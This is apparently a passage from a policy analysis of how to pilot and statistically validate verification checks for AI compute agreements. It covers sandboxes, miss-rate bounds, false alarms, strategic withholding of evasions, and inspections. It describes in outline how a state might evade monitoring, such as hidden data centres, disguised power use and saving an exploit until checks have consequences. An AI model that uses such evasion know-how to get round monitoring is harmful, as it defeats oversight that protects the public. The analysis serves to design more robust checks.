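Defenders can point out that the FCA publishes its criteria, accepts firms of any size and did not make the rules stricter for everyone else when it opened the sandbox. Cornelli and colleagues also found that small firms gained more than large ones, and that firms gained less if their chief executive had a background in law or financial regulation. These findings are good evidence against the charge that the sandbox mainly helps well-connected firms, though they cover only firms that were admitted. A trial of a checking tool leaves less room for favouritism, because the regulator can publish its opinion of the tool without certifying any participant.

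Sandboxes are also small. The FCA accepted 172 of 629 applications up to the end of 2023, according to its *10 Year Anniversary*. Its newer scheme for firms testing AI, the Supercharged Sandbox, received 132 applications and supported 23 firms, according to its *Theme 4*. Regulators say that close supervision takes a lot of staff time and that other firms can use the published guidance.

A small pilot is likely to reveal common problems but can easily miss rare ones. If half of all companies would misunderstand a requirement, the chance that none of Spain's 11 participants did is 0.5^11, or about 1 in 2,000. If a fault affects one system in ten, the chance that it affected none of theirs is 0.9^11, or 31%. Eleven participants are therefore enough to help improve a confusing guide, but far too few to establish that an assessment method seldom fails.

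Secrecy is the most serious of these weaknesses for verification. The FCA promises to keep proposals confidential, and an EU company can block publication of its exit report. Some secrecy is justified, because companies probably wouldn't show a regulator an unfinished product without it. But companies have little reason to publish unflattering reports, so the published ones will tend to look better than the rest. In New York, some employers similarly paid for bias audits and then kept them private.

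Case studies and guides can pass on lessons without revealing much about any one company, but they are less useful to a legislator who wants to know how often a check fails. To show this, organisers could publish totals across all participants, such as how many planted faults assessors found and missed. They could agree with the companies on which totals to publish before the trial begins. Otherwise participants may ask to remove an embarrassing number once they have seen it, as AI companies in METR's four-company pilot could do with their own information.

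## How much a successful pilot proves and what waiting for it costs

A check that catches all ten planted violations in a pilot could still miss a quarter of violations in the long run. More trials reduce this uncertainty, but an operator may save its best evasion method until the check has consequences, and trials with cooperative companies won't reveal it. Trials also take time, and some supporters of AI verification think little time is left.

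### What a perfect score proves

Suppose a check misses a fraction *m* of violations, and the organisers plant *n* violations independently. The chance that the check catches them all is (1 − *m*)^*n*. If it does, statisticians conventionally rule out any value of *m* that would produce this result less than 5% of the time, which leaves an upper bound on *m* of 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). This is close to 3/*n* when *n* is more than about 30.

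| Planted violations, all caught | Upper bound on the miss rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 188 | 1.6% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive the same formula for small medical trials. One example is cisplatin, a cancer drug whose initial dose permanently damages the hearing of up to 31% of patients. If seven patients took it with a protective treatment and none lost their hearing, doctors could conclude with 90% confidence that the true rate of hearing loss with the treatment was below 31%. That would justify a larger trial, but Carter and Woolson warn against inferring from a few patients that a treatment is harmless.

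All these figures assume that the trials are independent, which they often aren't. Kimpson's power monitor caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, which gives an upper bound of 1.6% on the miss rate. But the episodes came from only seven recordings, made on one chip on the same day, and 47 of them began while an alarm was already on. If each recording counts as one trial, the bound rises to 35%. The right figure is probably between the two.

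A pilot in working data centres would have the same problem. If the organisers planted ten violations in each of 20 buildings and caught all 200, the bound would be 1.5%. But if the check's success depended mostly on the building, perhaps because of its wiring, they would in effect have run only 20 trials, and the bound would be 14%. Adding buildings would then lower the bound much more than planting extra violations in the same ones.

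### False alarms at full scale

Kimpson's monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work on one chip. Nvidia's tracking software covers about 100,000 chips, and power monitors on that many would raise about 270,000 alarms a day at the same rate. Because that rate is estimated from a single alarm, the 95% interval runs from about 7,000 alarms a day to 1.5 million, and even 7,000 would be far too many to investigate.

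For the total to fall to 100 a day, each chip could raise only one false alarm every 24,000 hours. A pilot of 100 chips could test for this in 30 days, but it would have to run all 72,000 chip-hours without a false alarm. The result would apply only to the kinds of work those chips did that month.

Investigators also need to know what share of flags are correct. Suppose a country has exported a million chips, smugglers have diverted 0.1% of them, and a location check flags 95% of the diverted chips and 1% of the others. It flags 950 diverted chips and 9,990 others, so only about 9% of the flags are correct. In a pilot where the organisers had diverted half the chips themselves, about 99% would be correct. A vendor could truthfully advertise the 99%, so a pilot's report should separately give the share of diverted chips the check missed and the share of other chips it wrongly flagged. Each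 buyer could then estimate how many flags would be correct at the diversion rate they expect.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, examined the same problem in software that looks for hackers and concluded that the false alarm rate is what limits such a system's performance. In the chip example, catching every diverted chip instead of 95% of them would barely raise the share of flags that are correct, from 8.7% to 9.1%. Cutting false alarms from 1% to 0.1% would raise that share to 49%.

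*Intrusion Detection*, a set of UT Austin lecture slides, says that people may disable or ignore a system that often raises false alarms. Cloudflare's staff similarly left the company's certificate monitor switched off for some of its domains. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* says that acting on every signal is expensive but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless, and it proposes "waiting-time" policies for deciding how to respond.

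In AI verification, the checker could wait for a different test to confirm the first. If the second test had the same error rates, about 900 diverted chips and 100 honest ones would fail both, so 90% of the remaining flags would be correct. The number of missed chips would roughly double, from 50 to 98. This works only if the two tests' errors are unrelated. For example, an honest data centre with a bad network connection might fail any test that depends on the network.

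### Operators who plan to cheat

The arithmetic so far assumes that violations happen at random, but real violators choose how to cheat. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) examines ten ways to verify an AI agreement and suggests how a state might evade them. The state could hide a data centre from satellites by building it underground and pumping the heat into a large body of water. It could also disguise the electricity use by putting the data centre in a power plant, avoid customs checks by making chips at home, and reduce the risk of whistleblowers by keeping the project small.

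Suppose a red team tries ten evasions ten times each, and the check catches all 100 attempts. With 95% confidence, the miss rate across all the attempts is at most 3%. For any single evasion the bound is 26%, because the red team tried it only ten times. The bound for a single evasion is the relevant one, since a violator will use whichever evasion works best. The test gives no bound for evasions the red team didn't think of.

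Companies that cheat are also unlikely to volunteer, and a company's clean results don't add to *n* unless someone has checked its conduct by other means. According to a passage quoted in *Interdependent Autonomous Human–Machine Systems*, US investigators found that Volkswagen had spent a decade rigging millions of diesel vehicles to cheat emissions tests. A regulator who counted every pass as evidence that the tests worked would have grown more confident each year.

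An operator that has found a flaw in a check must also decide when to exploit it. *The rational timing of surprise* (Axelrod, 1979) studies this choice for resources such as spies, cracked codes and new weapons. Using such a resource can reveal it, so a government may save it for a more important occasion. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) analyses the same choice for stockpiles of unpublished software flaws.

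A pilot is unlikely to bring out the best evasions, because an operator can gain more by saving them until decisions depend on the check. Let *g* be what the operator gains by exploiting a flaw during the pilot, and *G* what it would gain by exploiting it later. Let *r* be the chance that using the flaw now exposes it, and *s* the chance that the flaw survives the pilot if it isn't used. Using the flaw both now and later is worth *g* + (1 − *r*)*sG*, and waiting is worth *sG*, so waiting is better when *rsG* is greater than *g*. If *r* is 10% and *s* is 80%, the operator should wait unless the gain during the pilot is more than 8% of the later gain. During shadow running the verdicts have no consequences, so fooling the check gains the operator almost nothing.

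Axelrod also concluded that better observation technology may increase the potential for surprise and deception. That could easily happen with AI verification, because a government that trusts a new check may cut back its other surveillance, and a violator who can evade the check would then gain more.

Organisers can't make operators reveal the flaws they know about, but they can pay other people to look for them. Intelligence agencies probably have the best attackers, but an agency that found a flaw in a treaty's monitoring equipment might keep it secret for its own government to use. An open contest with large prizes would reduce this problem. An operator that had saved an evasion would start using it after the pilot ended, so the checker also needs independent evidence from then on, such as surprise inspections and tips from employees.

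### When a pilot is worth the delay

Let *p* be the chance that a check has a flaw serious enough to make it useless, and *q* the chance that a pilot would find the flaw. Let *L* be the loss from relying on a flawed check, and *D* the loss from delay, including the pilot's own expenses. A government that relies on the check at once has an expected loss of *pL*. If it runs a pilot first, its expected loss is *D* + *p*(1 − *q*)*L*, where the second term comes from flaws the pilot misses. The pilot is therefore worth running when *pqL* is greater than *D*, assuming the government repairs or abandons a check it knows is flawed.

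For illustration, suppose *p* is 40%, *L* is 100 units, the pilot lasts six months, and *q* is 50% with a good red team and 10% without one.

| Cost of each month's delay | *D* for six months | Net benefit with a red team | Net benefit without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | +14 | −2 |
| 3 | 18 | +2 | −14 |
| 5 | 30 | −10 | −26 |

The pilot with a red team avoids an expected loss of 20, so it is worth running if each month of delay causes a loss of less than about 3.3. Without a red team, it avoids an expected loss of only 4, which doesn't justify even the least harmful delay in the table.

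People will probably also trust a clean result more than they should. If the pilot finds nothing, the chance of a serious flaw falls from *p* to *p*(1 − *q*)/(1 − *pq*). In the example, it falls from 40% to 25% with the red team, but only to 37.5% without it. Suppose the regulator takes the clean result as proof and cancels its inspections, which raises the loss from relying on a flawed check from 100 to 150. The expected loss with the weak pilot is then 0.4 × 0.9 × 150 = 54, compared with 40 without any pilot, so a weak pilot can do harm even if it delays nothing.

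Nobody knows these numbers precisely, but a government can estimate how likely a flaw must be to justify the pilot. That threshold is *D*/(*qL*), or 12% for the lowest value of *D* with a red team. Researchers have broken attestation hardware so often that a new check of that kind seems more than 12% likely to have a flaw.

*L* also varies greatly with how people use the check. It is small if the check only produces leads, and much larger if a clean result would persuade a government to stop its own research.

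### Reasons not to wait

Ansari makes the most specific argument against delay. Governments can require monitoring hardware in new chips because a few companies, mostly in allied countries, make nearly all advanced chips. Ansari expects that leverage to weaken as chip factories spread, algorithms become more efficient, and developers learn to train one model across many small sites. He estimates that governments could lose this opportunity by about 2032 on pessimistic assumptions, or 2036 on optimistic ones.

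The hardware that treaties most need would take six to eight years or more to develop and spread. Counting from Ansari's April 2026 paper, it would be in place in 2032 to 2034 at the earliest. That leaves two to four years for a separate pilot on the optimistic assumptions and no time for one on the pessimistic assumptions.

However, a pilot doesn't have to delay everything else. About four of those years are for getting the chips into data centres, and a red team could attack the first batch while factories made more. The manufacturer might then have to replace some chips it had already sold, but far fewer than if nobody looked for flaws until the rollout was complete.

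Ansari wants development to start immediately, but he opposes laws that treat immature mechanisms as if they already existed, because unenforceable rules damage regulators' credibility. He would begin with what works today, such as cloud companies' records of their customers' computing, and agree on standards for registering chips in the meantime.

A slow pilot's results may also go out of date. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) uses an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance falls to a third each year. That estimate now looks too cautious, but even at that rate, a training run that required 10,000 H100 chips in 2022 would have required only about 1,000 two years later. By the end of a two-year pilot restricted to the largest data centres, the same training could be possible in smaller ones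 that the pilot doesn't monitor.

Attackers will improve too. Scher and Thiergart cite a description of today's most capable attackers as an operation with about 1,000 people and up to a billion dollars. They suggest that a state might instead use 100,000 AI systems near or above the level of human experts. A check that withstood a human red team this year might not withstand such an attack, so red teams should use the best AI tools available and repeat their tests when better tools appear.

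People who dislike a rule can also use a trial to postpone it, as critics accused the White House of doing with CORRTEX. The party that asks for more testing often isn't the one harmed by the delay. If an AI company avoids binding checks for another six months, the public bears most of the risk.

Even well-meant trials can run too long, because the organisers can always learn a little more. The formula for a perfect score can help them decide when to stop. Going from 100 successful trials to 200 lowers the bound on the miss rate from 3% to 1.5%, but going from 1,000 to 1,100 lowers it only from 0.30% to 0.27%. By then, more trials of the same kind are hardly worth any delay, although testing a new kind of attack might be.

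### Testing under a law already in force

A legislature can make the pilot part of a binding law. The law would require operators to install the new check immediately, but the results wouldn't count until a later date. Until then, the regulator would continue to rely on its existing powers. This would bring in operators who would never have volunteered and remove much of the downside of delay. An operator could still hold back a way of evading the check until the results counted.

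The law would also have to settle what happens if the unproven check flags something alarming. A reasonable rule would let the regulator investigate by other means but not punish anyone on the basis of the flag alone. The investigations would also show how many of the flags were correct.

Moving from shadow running to reliance requires both a date and a standard. The Chip Security Act sets a detailed timetable, but no maximum error rate that the mechanisms must meet before exporters have to use them. A better law might make a check binding on 1 January 2029 unless it had missed too many planted violations. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 5%, the organisers could run 59 trials with no misses, 93 with at most one, or 124 with at most two. They would have to choose one of these in advance, because starting with 59 and adding more trials after each miss would give a bad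 check several chances to pass.

An automatic start date requires whoever wants more time to justify the delay. But a bad check could come into force because nobody ran the trials. The law could prevent this by making the outcome depend on why the trials didn't happen. If operators had obstructed them, the check would become binding anyway, but if the government had failed to organise them, the check's verdicts would remain advisory and inspections would continue.

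Using several checks together would make it safer to start before any of them is perfect. Wasil and colleagues compare this to stacking slices of Swiss cheese, where each slice covers holes in the others. If three checks each miss 30% of violations independently, only 2.7% escape all three. But if 10% of violators know an evasion that defeats every check, about 12% escape, and adding similar checks cannot bring that below 10%.

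The checks should therefore rely on different sources of evidence. Anyone who extracts a chip's key may be able to forge both its location report and its workload report, but can't use the key to stop an employee from talking to the regulator. Whistleblowing also has a track record in other fields. Wasil and colleagues describe how three whistleblowers exposed misuse of customer funds at the bank Merrill Lynch, which led to a $415 million settlement in 2016 and $83 million in rewards. An AI regulator could set up a similar whistleblower programme while it tested the hardware.

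Extra checks bring extra false alarms. If each of three checks flags 1% of honest chips, and any one of them can trigger an investigation, together they flag about 3%. The regulator could require two checks to agree before it acts, but it would then miss more violations. Shadow running would let it compare these rules on the same data before choosing one.

### Inspections while the technology matures

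Governments could also send inspectors until the technology is ready. Scher and Thiergart argue that greater access, such as physical inspections of data centres, can often substitute for mechanisms that don't yet work. They assume a difficult case, in which governments such as those of the United States and China check each other and either might spend billions of dollars on cheating.

To track chips, each country would declare its AI data centres and register the chips in them. Inspectors would count the chips, compare a random sample with the register, and install cameras and controls at the exits so that nobody could move chips unnoticed between visits. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart judged that this was already technically feasible, but that secure location reports from the chips themselves were at least two years away. In April 2026 Ansari thought that versions with strong protection against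 tampering still needed research.

Inspectors could even limit what the chips do without reading the operator's code. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into pods of perhaps 128 chips, with fast connections inside each pod and very slow ones to everything else. A pod could still answer text queries, which need little outside traffic, but it could not usefully join a large training run, in which thousands of chips have to exchange updates. Inspectors would use cameras and their own visits to confirm that nobody had added a faster cable.

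Suppose the pods are training a model with 400 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, each update is 800 gigabytes, and a pod limited to 100 megabytes a second would need more than two hours to send it. Writing 100,000 tokens of text a second takes only about 0.4 megabytes a second, well under that limit. But Ansari cites research that cuts the traffic needed for large-scale training a hundredfold, which would shorten the two hours to 80 seconds. To restore the delay, inspectors would have to lower the limit to 1 megabyte a second. That would still allow the text, but probably not much work with images or video. A pilot on a few pods could show whether any limit blocks training while leaving enough bandwidth for permitted work.

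The main disadvantage of inspections is the access they require. The 2026 *Summary* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit where Scher and Thiergart wrote their report, says that countries could begin inspections almost immediately but would need a tighter and more detailed agreement. MIRI acknowledges this obstacle even though it has a strong reason to want verification to be possible soon, since it believes that building powerful AI under current conditions would most likely kill everyone. Disputes over access delayed nuclear verification for years, and rival states might take as long to agree on inspections as engineers would take to improve the chips. A domestic regulator would have an easier time, because a legislature can require companies to let inspectors in.

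Inspectors also need to know which sites to inspect. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a cluster of 5,000 H100 chips draws about 6 megawatts, while roughly 500 data centres worldwide already have a capacity of more than 10 megawatts. A state could hide several such clusters in ordinary data centres and combine them for one large training run. They think a determined state could easily afford this even if it added 30% to the cost. Scher and Thiergart would therefore concentrate on tracking chips from the fewer than 20 factories that make the most advanced ones. That works well for new chips, but millions were already in use in 2024 without any central register.

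Scher and Thiergart want research to continue alongside inspections. They estimate that a secure monitoring processor, sealed in a tamper-proof case beside an existing chip, would take one to three years to prepare, and that new chips with stronger security would take two to five. If a national government made verification a priority, minimal versions of many mechanisms could be ready within months. They worry that governments will wait for a disaster before starting and then have too little time.

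Inspections would also help with the pilot. Suppose inspectors who would notice any violation visited 299 randomly chosen sites that a new check had passed, and found none. The regulator could then be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the passed sites were breaking the rules. This would be evidence about real operators, including those that never volunteered. To measure the check's miss rate, the organisers would still have to plant violations, because if real ones were rare enough, inspectors would find none even if the check were useless.
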